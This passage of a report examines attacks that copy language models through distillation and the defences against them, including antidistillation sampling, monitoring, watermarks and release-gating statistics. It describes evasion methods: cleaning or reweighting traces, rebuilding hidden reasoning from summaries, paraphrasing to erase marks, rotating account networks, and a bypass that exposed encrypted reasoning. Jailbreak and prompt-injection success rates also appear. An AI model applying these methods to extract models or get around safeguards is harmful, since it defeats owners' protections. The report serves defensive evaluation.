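| Query budget | Total requests to the target | Varied |
| Data budget | Different questions available to the attacker | 5,231 |
| Interface | What customers may send, how the company processes the answer, and what comes back | Text only, with or without an option to write the opening words of the answer |

A query budget limits how many requests an attacker can send, while a data budget limits how many different questions they have. The two are separate because good questions are hard to write, but repeating one takes only another request. An attacker with 5,000 questions and 10,000 requests can ask some questions again and keep the better answers, whereas one with 10,000 questions and 5,000 requests has to leave half of them out. Readers can't tell which of these attackers a test represents if it reports only "5,000 queries".

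Libon and colleagues apply the scheme to antidistillation sampling, using the same kinds of target, stand-in and copy as Savani and colleagues. They consider only settings that leave the target with at least 70% accuracy on GSM8K, which means a λ of 0.107 or less. Their weakest attacker has the original budget and interface but cleans the collected text in simple ways before training. The cleaning needs no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence, yet it raised the copy's accuracy well above the figure originally reported.

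Whether the defence is judged to work also depends on the interface. Some companies let customers supply the start of the model's answer, but Anthropic removed this option from Claude Opus 4.6 and later models. The case study shows that such modest changes to the assumed attacker are enough to reverse the conclusion.

Allouah and others treated the problem as a game between the defence and the copier. Their copier estimates how useful each trace is for training and gives the better ones more weight. Libon and colleagues report that defences were significantly less effective against this adaptive copier than against a passive one. This is because a perturbed trace that remains useful to customers usually still contains correct reasoning, which a selective copier can find.

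### What further training does to the defence

Javaheri and colleagues raise the more basic objection that earlier studies measured the copy too soon. A company that wants a competitive model will probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning, as many developers already do with their own models. The original model's owner cares how good the copy is after both steps.

In their experiments, models generally did better with reinforcement learning than with distillation, and best with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Distillation seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to succeed on the first attempt. Traces can be useful for distillation even if they contain mistakes, because they only have to give reinforcement learning a starting point.

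Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the target's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. Each strength made the copy worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the copies trained at the two lower strengths had almost caught up with the copy trained on ordinary traces. They also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the copier still benefited from the target's degraded answers. At the highest strength the damage to the copy lasted, but the target's own answers were very bad. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a company to accept.

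The results for summaries are more worrying, since leading companies rely on summaries. The study used a weak model to expand summaries into approximate traces, which only had to be about as useful for training as the hidden reasoning, not match it. After reinforcement learning, copies trained on the approximate traces improved about as much as copies trained on full traces. The study covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and all three companies approved publication after seeing the results.

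This seems to contradict OpenAI's experiment, in which full traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI trained its copy on the summaries without filling them out. Its figures would then overstate how well summaries protect against a copier who fills them out first. The amount of reinforcement learning may also matter. OpenAI used only a little, and the advantage of full traces on SEC-bench Pro still shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8, but on ExploitBench it grew from 6.4 points to 9.8.

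The models and tasks also differed a great deal. Javaheri and colleagues had only enough computing power to run reinforcement learning on models with up to three billion parameters, and they tested those models on mathematics. A summary of a mathematical solution may contain nearly everything that matters, but a summary of a long security investigation leaves out many dead ends and small decisions, so the investigation may be much harder to reconstruct. If so, summaries would protect best where companies are most worried about misuse, but nobody has shown this yet.

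Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably won't work if it leaks enough information to reconstruct approximate traces. Leaving information out of the final answers would make reconstruction harder, but a researcher who asks for a proof needs all its steps, as a copier does. They suggest exploring defences that act on large batches of requests instead of single answers.

### Ten defences under the same conditions

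Each of these studies used its own models, questions and attackers, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement comes from the defences. MEA-Bench, which Liu and colleagues released in October 2026, reduces this problem by adding ten defences to their comparison of six extraction attacks, normally at 1,000 queries each. The attacker sees only text and doesn't know the defence's secret settings.

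Capability is average accuracy on six standard tests. Fidelity has a separate score, on a scale where 1 means identical and a score near 0 means no more alike than unrelated texts. Without any defence, the attacks gave these results:

| Attack | What the copy learns from | Capability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The target's answers as they stand | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Comparisons between the target's answers and the copy's | 61.12% | 0.338 |
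| Model Leeching | Short answers picked out of the target's text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Answers to questions built up from a few starting ones | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | The target's answers and repeated attempts by the copy | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | A contest with a model that tries to tell copy from target | 55.80% | 0.148 |

Model Leeching produced one of the most capable copies, but also by far the least faithful. It kept the solutions but discarded the target's writing style.

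SeqKD, the simplest attack, came within 0.02 points of the highest average capability score, so a developer might reasonably use it for a first test before release. But the averages hide large differences. GAD had the lowest average but the best score on school mathematics, at 86.05%.

The ten defences have four different aims, so Liu and colleagues didn't combine them into a single ranking.

| Aim | Defences | Main result |
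|---|---|---|
| Make the copy worse | Antidistillation sampling, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | Antidistillation sampling held back QEDKS but hardly affected SeqKD or SODA; DOGe gave mixed results; Trace Rewriting had a modest but more consistent effect |
| Leave a detectable mark in the copy | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity | The mark often failed to show up; GINSEW's was clearest in copies made with QEDKS |
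| Recognise copying from the questions | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | MMD and SEAT recognised QEDKS, but SeqKD's questions looked much like ordinary use |
| Tell copies from unrelated models | DuFFin | It worked for QEDKS but not for SeqKD or SODA |

QEDKS is the easiest attack to stop or detect in every group. A company that tested its defences only against QEDKS could conclude that most of them worked, and then have its model copied with the much simpler SeqKD. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's answers can disrupt one method of learning from them, while another method avoids the change or even makes use of it.

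Savani and colleagues had found a large effect on a copy trained directly on the target's answers, which is essentially what SeqKD does. The results may differ because of the questions used. They designed their defence to damage a chosen skill and measured the damage on that kind of task, whereas MEA-Bench mixes mathematics with general knowledge, common sense and everyday requests, and a company with a general-purpose model has many such skills to protect.

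Liu and colleagues also tested two attacks that reword the answers before training to try to remove a hidden mark. Both weakened the Radioactivity defence's mark. Paraphrasing reduced the copy's capability from 58.05% to 56.05% and its fidelity from 0.377 to 0.173. Translating the answers into French and back reduced capability to 48.62% and fidelity to 0.088. Rewording the answers to erase the mark can therefore remove much of what made them worth copying. The attacks could not be used to assess erasure for ADFP, because its mark had not appeared in the copy even without rewording.

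The benchmark also tested four of the attacks with budgets between 100 and 10,000 queries. More queries didn't always help. SeqKD's capability stayed about the same, QEDKS's fell, and Model Leeching's dropped most sharply between 1,000 and 10,000. Fidelity also fell sharply for SeqKD and SODA at the largest budget. Real campaigns use far more than 1,000 queries. The benchmark also doesn't add reinforcement learning after copying, so it doesn't test Javaheri and colleagues' main objection.

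### A test that would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about a quantity that a developer could measure, namely how much of the target's help survives the defence once a capable copier has finished training. A fair test would train several versions of the same starting model. One would get no help from the target, another would get the protected outputs, and a third would get the full traces. All of them would then have the same reinforcement learning, continued until their scores stopped improving. Here is an invented result:

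| Training material | Score straight after copying | Score after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the target | 40% | 58% |
| Protected outputs | 48% | 66% |
| Full traces | 60% | 68% |
| Share of the benefit kept | 40% | 80% |

A tester who measured the benefit only after copying would conclude that the defence removed most of it, but after further training the copier has kept four-fifths. If real results for large models and long tasks looked like this, Javaheri and colleagues would be right about the defences that companies use now. If the share kept stayed near 40% after further training, hiding or altering the reasoning would help considerably.

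The copier in the test has to know about the defence and be free to process the collected answers before training, or the result will be open to the same criticism as the earlier ones. The testers would need to repeat the comparison with starting models of several sizes and families, at more than one query budget, and on programming and security tasks as well as mathematics. They would also need to measure how much worse customers' answers become at the same defence setting, since any defence can look strong if it makes the answers bad enough.

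A copy's final score may not reflect the full value of a defence. If a copy trained on protected outputs eventually catches up but needs ten times as much computing power to do so, the defence has made copying much less attractive, even though it did not prevent it. A delay may also be enough for a company whose models stay ahead for only a few months. Test reports should therefore include the computing power each copy needed to reach a given score.

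Outside researchers can run this test on open models because they can see the full traces. Only the companies have the traces for the leading commercial models, so the companies would have to run the test themselves or give independent testers access. OpenAI says it will continue its experiments with other copies and training methods.

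## Whether extraction is better stopped by watching use

Output perturbation defences and hidden reasoning apply to every customer, since any of them could be copying the model. A company can instead leave the answers unchanged and look for the customers who are collecting them. Supporters of this approach argue that copying is a pattern across many requests and accounts, which a developer can't see by testing a single model before release.

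Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a typical prompt from a distillation attack, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. An honest customer might well send the same prompt. It looked suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

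The number of requests from each account can be very small. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI received 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning from 4,000 users over two days in July 2026, an average of four per user.

### Recognising copying from the queries

PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, is an early detector of extraction attacks on image classifiers. It records each customer's queries and measures the distance from each new image to the nearest earlier one that the classifier put in the same class. For ordinary pictures, these distances roughly follow the bell curve of a normal distribution. The attacks of the time made many of their queries by altering earlier ones in small, regular steps, which distorts the curve. PRADA runs a standard statistical test on the distances and raises an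 alarm if they stray too far from the curve. It detected every earlier attack the researchers tried, with no false alarms.

A copier who sends ordinary photographs, as in the Knockoff Nets attack, doesn't leave this trace. *MISLEADER* (2025) notes that most existing defences still rely on the assumption that a copier's queries look different from normal ones. This assumption is especially doubtful for language models, because good training questions are often ones a customer might ask. In MEA-Bench, the detectors recognised one elaborate attack, but the simplest attack's questions looked much like ordinary use.

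Before release, a developer can take recorded traffic from an earlier version, mix in simulated copying, and count how many copiers the detector catches and how many real customers it wrongly flags. Because the traffic is recorded, this test doesn't show how real copiers would react to the detector. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a company that sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to obtain Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company then based a larger campaign on the ones that had worked.

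### A theoretical limit on query detection

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) examines whether any detector of this kind could be guaranteed to work. An observational defence judges customers by their queries alone. It is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops anyone whose queries would let them reconstruct the model. Karchmer proved that, for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent, no efficient defence with a basic form of completeness can also be sound. The proof assumes that a well-known problem in cryptography is as hard as researchers believe.

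In the learning parity with noise problem, someone holds a secret row of bits and gives out many clues about it. Each clue states whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, and a fixed share of the clues are false. Finding the secret would be easy if every clue were true, but with some false, nobody knows a fast method, and the clues look like random bits. Karchmer used this to construct queries that no efficient detector can tell from an honest customer's, although a copier with a secret key can decode the answers. A cleverer statistical test wouldn't help, because the proof covers all efficient tests.

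The theorem is about simple models, and it doesn't provide a practical way to copy a large language model unnoticed. It also leaves out everything a company knows besides the queries, such as who paid for them. A detector that misses some copying may still make copying too expensive to be worthwhile. But the result rules out a general guarantee of detection, so a detector that has caught every known attack may still miss a new one, much as an image classifier that has survived every known attack may still be fooled by a new one.

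### Linking accounts and limiting use

Much of the practical work is finding out which accounts belong together. In the traffic that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, the accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Once a company has linked accounts, it can ban them together. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI bans thousands of linked accounts in a week, and sometimes tens of thousands.

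Banning one group of accounts may not stop extraction. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Resellers make extraction harder to stop by mixing it with other people's requests. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

A developer can test account linking by creating a group of accounts and checking whether the software connects them. But those accounts will share only the clues the developer thought to include, and only live traffic shows what accounts in real networks have in common.

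Usage limits are easier to test in advance, at least in part. Before release, the developer can measure how good a copy gets with a given number of queries, but not how many accounts a copier can obtain, which depends on the black market. The better copy of the invented image classifier took 22,000 queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, a copier would need 22 days with one account, but one day with 22 accounts.

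*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) suggests a different kind of limit: the customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives each answer, and queries that reveal more about the model get harder puzzles. In the paper's tests, copying took up to 100 times as much computation, and ordinary use took at most twice as much. The method works only if a copier's queries reveal more about the model than other people's do.

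### Marks that may identify a copy

None of these controls affects someone who copies a model without opening an account. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from outside vendors, which had logged them while passing requests along. If Claude's answers had contained a hidden mark, the transcripts would have contained it too.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes two ways to check whether a suspect model is a copy. If the owner watermarked the target by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, the owner can try those inputs on the suspect. Without a watermark, the owner can use dataset inference, which tests for signs that the suspect learned from the target's training data. For language models, the watermark may instead be a slight bias in word choice, which a copy can pick up in training.

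Suppose the owner of the image classifier has 20 secret images, and unrelated classifiers give the owner's chosen wrong label 10% of the time. A suspect model gives that label for 8 of them. If the images are independent, an unrelated model would do so for at least 8 only about once in 2,400 times. This is good evidence against a single suspect. But an owner who checked 1,000 unrelated models would have about a one-in-three chance of falsely accusing at least one, so a wide search needs a stricter threshold or a second set of images.

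An owner can do most of this testing before release by training some copies and some unrelated models and counting how often the mark appears in each. The testing is worthwhile because marks were often missing from the copies in MEA-Bench, and *Proof-of-Learning* warns that a copier may be able to remove them. To check for the mark after release, the owner also needs access to the suspect model. Even a clear match wouldn't show how the rival got the material, since marked text can reach a training set through resellers or public web pages. A mark doesn't prevent copying, so its value depends on whether a court, a government or the rival's customers would act on it.

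### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

The accusations began before 2026. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, roughly 700 per account. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

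The September threat report accuses seven Chinese companies and gives much larger totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
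| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

(The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the traffic lasted all three months.)

These totals are not counts of new training examples. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers its answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

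OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes the July campaign behind the figure of four prompts per user. OpenAI first saw low-level activity at the start of July. By 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. They had found a way to make the model reveal in one conversation the encrypted reasoning from another, without breaking the encryption.

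This case supports testing before release as well as monitoring. Monitoring revealed the number of accounts, but the weakness was in the product. A tester with one account might have found it. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

Outsiders can't easily check who was responsible. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, which it bases on internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the campaign it reported to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his report, published the same day, contains no reply.

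The US government has made similar accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory that names six companies, including StepFun, which is not among the seven that Anthropic accused.

### What Anthropic's estimate measures

In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that early evidence suggested new measures had reduced the data that copiers collected from Claude by around 90 to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the measures. Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning, added classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and tightened usage limits for accounts that keep trying. It said the classifiers' false-positive rate was below 0.1%. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Anthropic said the classifiers had already blocked several new kinds of attack,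 including requests to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language.

This estimate isn't comparable with a success rate from a test before release, such as the 0.2% in OpenAI's internal test. The amount that copiers collect depends on three things:

data collected = attempts × success rate × data per success

A test before release measures only the success rate, and only for attacks that the tester chose. Anthropic's estimate reflects all three. If bans cut the number of attempts by 80% and the success rate fell by 75%, copiers would collect 95% less data. If the success rate fell by 95% but copiers tried 20 times as often, they would collect as much as before.

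A company can also count only the copying it notices. Suppose copiers collected 100 million tokens a day, 80 million of them through accounts the company had identified. After a round of bans, they collect 4 million a day through identified accounts and still collect 20 million through accounts it hasn't identified. The company would see a 95% drop, but the real drop would be 76%. A laboratory test doesn't have this problem because the tester knows about every attack.

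The estimate may also cover only part of the data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. If the 90 to 99% estimate covers only reasoning, copiers could still be collecting ordinary answers and summaries, which Javaheri and colleagues found useful for training.

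Copiers can also switch to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable because of its cybersecurity safeguards and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model. A large fall in extraction on one platform may therefore be a much smaller fall overall. Anthropic makes this point when it urges other companies to adopt similar defences.

### What monitoring costs honest customers

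Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for copiers, but honest customers also pay for requests that Anthropic blocked by mistake. At a rate just under 0.1%, a developer whose software sends 2,000 requests a day would still have almost two blocked by mistake each day, on average.

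Users also face burdens that the false-positive rate doesn't measure. Developers with API accounts created after 31 August can't edit the earlier context of a conversation with the newest models, so some have had to change their software. Anthropic may ask customers to prove their identity if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Academic researchers could also run into trouble, because sending thousands of systematic questions to evaluate a model may look a lot like copying it.

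The company also loses money when it turns copiers away, since they are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic. A company under financial pressure might be tempted to monitor use less closely. This temptation is weaker with fixed safeguards tested before release, because nobody has to decide whether to turn away a particular customer.

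### Whether distillation is theft

The dispute is about training on a competitor's outputs without permission. Hardly anyone objects to distillation itself, which even the three US agencies call "legitimate and useful".

Critics see this as an ordinary way to learn from a competitor's product, especially when the copier has paid for the answers. Some also find the complaint hypocritical, since AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. The headline of *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes the joke "How the turn tables".

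US law gives the companies only limited support. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current law. Distillation often breaches the terms of service, but calling every such breach theft would leave the word without a clear limit. LawAI considers it more serious if the copier used false identities or got around access limits in other ways, which could support a civil or criminal claim. Anthropic alleges such conduct, including the use of stolen credit cards and stolen access keys.

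If LawAI is right, the companies' best legal evidence will come from account records rather than from tests of how closely a rival's model resembles theirs. A competitor that bought access under its own name would also be much harder to accuse of theft, even if it built an equally good copy.

### How much copying contributes to a rival model

The US agencies say that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains each time they distil a new generation of US models. Sceptics reply that these companies also have skilled researchers and training methods of their own, and that the number of exchanges doesn't show what they achieved. In Anthropic's February figures, for example, DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

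Small amounts of data can matter, though. Anthropic says that distillation significantly improved models in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes a legitimate use of distillation. After DeepSeek trained a public model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, the public model solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition. It solved only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. But a company with a stronger starting model, or more computing power for its own training, might gain much less from a competitor's answers.

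The best evidence would come from a rival's own records of how many of the collected answers went into training, at which stage, and how much computing power the company used. The rival could then retrain the model without those answers, keep everything else the same, and compare the two versions. Only the rival can do this at full scale, and it has little reason to publish the result. Outsiders could try a smaller version with a model whose parameters are public, but the comparison would understate the effect if that model had already learned from the target's outputs.

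Anthropic's new measures may provide some indirect evidence. If they have cut off most of the data, and other companies do the same, developers that depend on copying should improve more slowly than similar developers that don't. The effect could take months to appear because the accused companies can keep using the data they have already collected. It would also be hard to separate from other causes, such as a shortage of chips. If the accused companies kept up their pace for a year without new data, the claim that copying is the core of their strategy would look much weaker.

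## How test results should count in the release decision

Monitoring only produces evidence once a model is in service, so the team has to base the release decision on a few test results with known gaps. It can require a fixed score, require the new version to do no worse than the one in service, or argue that an attack would cost more than the attacker could gain from it.

### A fixed threshold

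A fixed threshold is a score that every version has to reach, such as 50% robust accuracy under a named set of attacks. The team can choose it before seeing any results. When a launch date is close, people find reasons to accept 46%, and a written rule makes that harder.

A good threshold is based on how much harm the owner can tolerate, not on leaderboard scores. Suppose the owner of a car park uses a classifier to spot forged permits, expects about 200 forgeries a year, and can accept ten getting through. The classifier then has to catch 95% of the forgeries, including those made by someone who knows how it works.

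A threshold is hard to apply because the score depends on the attack. The invented image classifier scored 55.0% under the standard suite and 41.0% under an attack adapted to its defence, so whether it passes a 50% threshold depends on which attack the rule names. If the rule names only the suite, developers have a reason to tune the model to it. If the rule requires testing against the strongest known attack, a model that passed in March may fail in April, without having changed, because a stronger attack has been found. The April result is more accurate, but the team should agree in advance what to do if a model already in service fails.

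### No worse than the version in service

One release rule is for the team to run the same attacks on the old and new versions of the model and block the new one if it does clearly worse. Nobody has to agree on what score is good enough, and the attacks can be imperfect as long as both versions use the same defence.

Comparing the versions image by image helps show whether a change in robustness is due to chance. Suppose the old version classifies 550 of 1,000 images correctly under attack and the new one 530. If the two tests used different images, the drop could easily be chance, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 2.4. If they used the same images, the tester can focus on those that only one version classified correctly. Suppose there are 80 of these, 50 that only the old version got right and 30 that only the new one did. If the versions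 were equally robust, the 80 images should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 30 times.

The rule's main weakness is that small losses add up. A loss of half a point is too small to detect, so the new version passes and becomes the standard for the next one. After 20 such releases, the model has lost 10 points without failing once. Testers can prevent this by also comparing each version with a fixed older one.

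The comparison can also mislead. If the new version has a new defence, the saved attacks may not suit it, and the version will look more robust than it is. A more capable language model may be more dangerous at the same attack success rate, because a successful jailbreak gives the attacker more capable help. A first release has no earlier version to compare with.

### An attack that costs more than it gains

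An owner can accept that an attack is possible and still argue that nobody would bother. An attacker who only wants money will continue as long as

chance of success × gain from a success > cost of an attempt

Suppose a shop automatically refunds customers who send a photograph of a damaged parcel. Each altered photograph costs a fraudster $1 in time and fees and has a 2% chance of bringing in $30. The average return is 60 cents for each dollar spent, so the fraud loses money. The shop can make it even less profitable without changing the model, by capping refunds or checking new accounts.

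For tests of copying, Libon and colleagues recommend basing the attacker's budget on the cost of the next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch, rather than on the size of a benchmark. If a defence makes the answers worse, honest customers will repeat some questions until they get a correct answer, so they also suggest allowing the attacker at least as many requests as those customers would make. In their experiments with antidistillation sampling, that allowance let the attacker undo nearly all the damage to the copy at the stronger settings they considered.

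Costs can fall quickly. If software reduced the price of an attempt to 10 cents, the refund fraud would earn 50 cents a time. Only the first person to use a method bears the cost of inventing it, and some attackers don't want money. Most importantly, the inequality leaves out harm to the victim, which can be serious even when the attacker profits little. A trick that gains the attacker $30 might cost somebody else $30,000 or injure them.

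### Matching the rule to the system

For a small classifier that the team retrains often, the best main rule is that a new version must do no worse than the one in service, with a fixed minimum to prevent gradual decline across releases. The check can run automatically overnight, so people need to look only at the failures. The cost argument is useful for the extraction result because the owner's loss from extraction is mostly commercial.

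A safety-critical system needs a fixed threshold based on how much harm is tolerable. The team should judge the system by the lowest credible figure, which is certified accuracy where a proof is possible. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, the team can demand a proof of every listed property and treat one counterexample as a failure. For large image networks, the threshold has to apply to the whole system, including its backup sensors and safe ways to stop. The best CIFAR-10 model classifies only about 75% of images correctly under attack, far below what a safety engineer would accept from a network acting alone.

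The best basis for deciding whether to release a public language model is how much effort a successful attack takes. Expert testers keep finding universal jailbreaks, so requiring a success rate of zero would block every release, and whether a model meets any higher limit depends on which requests the tester chose. A developer can instead specify which attackers the safeguards should withstand and show how much effort an attack takes, as the UK AI Security Institute asks in its principles. Comparing versions on a fixed set of attacks is still useful for detecting weaker safeguards, and OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2 because its resistance to jailbreaks had fallen. For the most serious kinds of misuse, the developer could add a fixed minimum, such as a number of hours that skilled testers must spend attacking the model without success.

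### How precise a score is

A test uses a sample of images, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a score s measured on n images, the usual approximate 95% interval is

s ± 1.96 × √( s × (1 − s) / n )

If the model classifies 550 of 1,000 images correctly, the standard error is 0.0157, so the 95% confidence interval is 55.0% plus or minus 3.1 points, or about 52% to 58%. If the team repeated the test many times with fresh images from the same source, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of such images. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many images.

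A cautious team compares the lower end of the interval with the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a score of 550 passes, but a score of 520 doesn't, because its interval starts at about 49%.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which images were chosen. It doesn't account for attacks that nobody ran, which can matter far more. The adapted attack's result of 41.0% is about 11 points below the bottom of the interval. Customers' photographs may also differ from the test images in ways the formula can't reflect.

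An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a success rate above zero. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and 300 trials, that chance is 4.9%. A tester who sees no success in 300 trials can rule out rates much above 1% with 95% confidence, but a rate near 1% remains possible. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a success.

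### From one attempt to many

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that succeeds in 0.2% of attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and about an 86% chance in 1,000. An attacker who keeps trying may therefore be almost certain to succeed, even if the rate per attempt looks negligible in a report.

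Real attempts are seldom independent. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula, which assumes independence, gives a 98% chance of at least one success after 20 attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured figure after 200 attempts without safeguards was 78.6%. Some tasks were probably much harder to hijack than others, so many of the later attempts were on tasks where the attack had little chance.

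This is why nobody can simply put a published average into the formula. Suppose an attack succeeds in 0.2% of all attempts across 500 tasks. If every task is equally weak, 1,000 attempts on any one of them have about an 86% chance of at least one success. But the average would be the same if the attack always succeeded on one task and never on the other 499. Then 1,000 attempts on a task picked at random would have only a 0.2% chance of any success, while an attacker who knew the weak task would succeed on the first attempt.

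Averages over attackers cause the same problem. OpenAI's 0.2% figure for hidden reasoning combined six attacking models, but a copier would choose the strongest.

The attempts can also affect one another. If a classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture, sending that picture again doesn't improve the attacker's chances. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the company suspends an account after 50 attempts, its owner never gets to 1,000. Measuring success directly is more reliable, with results recorded for each task after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, up to the number a real attacker could make.

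### Changes that void a result

Under ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the text of the standard EN 304 223, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The standard doesn't define "major", so each team needs its own list. These changes belong on it:

| Change | Why the old result no longer holds | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
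| The interface accepts or returns something new | Each query may reveal more or give the attacker more control | The extraction test and black-box attacks |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data | The parameters change, and robustness or refusals may weaken even if the new data has nothing to do with security | All the tests |
| Compression, such as storing parameters with fewer digits | Some decisions change, and rounding can hide the gradient and make a weaker model look stronger | All attacks, including some without gradients, and any proofs |
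| New tools for an AI agent | Hostile text can arrive by a new route, and the agent can do more damage | Prompt injection through each tool |
| A new defence | The adapted attack no longer fits it | A new adaptive attack |

A small change to the interface can make a model easier to copy, even when the model and its defence stay the same. When Libon and colleagues let the copier supply the opening word of each answer, the copy's accuracy rose by about five percentage points at every query budget they tried. With larger budgets, this almost cancelled the effect of the defence, antidistillation sampling.

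Removing unused features reduces retesting. ETSI requires developers to manage the risks of functions that a product doesn't need, such as a model's ability to handle several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. ETSI also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply to others. A hash is a short code that changes if the file does, so a team can record one beside each test result to show which parameters it tested.

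A test can also lose its value if the team repeats it. Suppose the true robust accuracy is 48% and the gate is 50%. On a sample of 1,000 images, the model has about an 11% chance of passing by luck. If the team retrains it ten times without making it any more robust, and tests each version on fresh images, at least one version has a more than two in three chance of passing. Reusing the same images causes another problem, because developers learn which ones the model gets wrong and adjust the training until it gets them right. The usual remedy is to keep a second set of images for the final decision only. The team should also record how many versions it tested, since a pass on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

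### Accuracy and usefulness

Whether adversarial training is worth the 8 points or so of ordinary accuracy that it usually costs depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Suppose an ordinary model classifies 94% of normal pictures and none of the attacked ones correctly, while a robust model manages 86% and 50%. If q is the share of pictures that come from attackers, the robust model makes fewer mistakes when

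0.50 × q > 0.08 × (1 − q)

The robust model is the better choice only if q, the share of pictures that are attacks, is above about 14%. A service that sorts holiday photographs is unlikely to face that many attacks. But a mistake that an attacker has chosen usually does more harm than an accidental one. If it does 50 times as much harm, the robust model is the better choice once q exceeds about 0.3%.

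The share of attacks also depends on the model. People attack more where attacks work, so figures from a well-defended service will underestimate how many attacks an undefended one would attract.

Defending a language model against attacks makes it less useful mostly by causing it to refuse harmless requests. Before testing, the team should therefore set limits on how often it refuses such requests and how often attacks succeed. The team should also limit how much defences against copying can worsen answers for honest customers.

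### Does robust training make copying easier?

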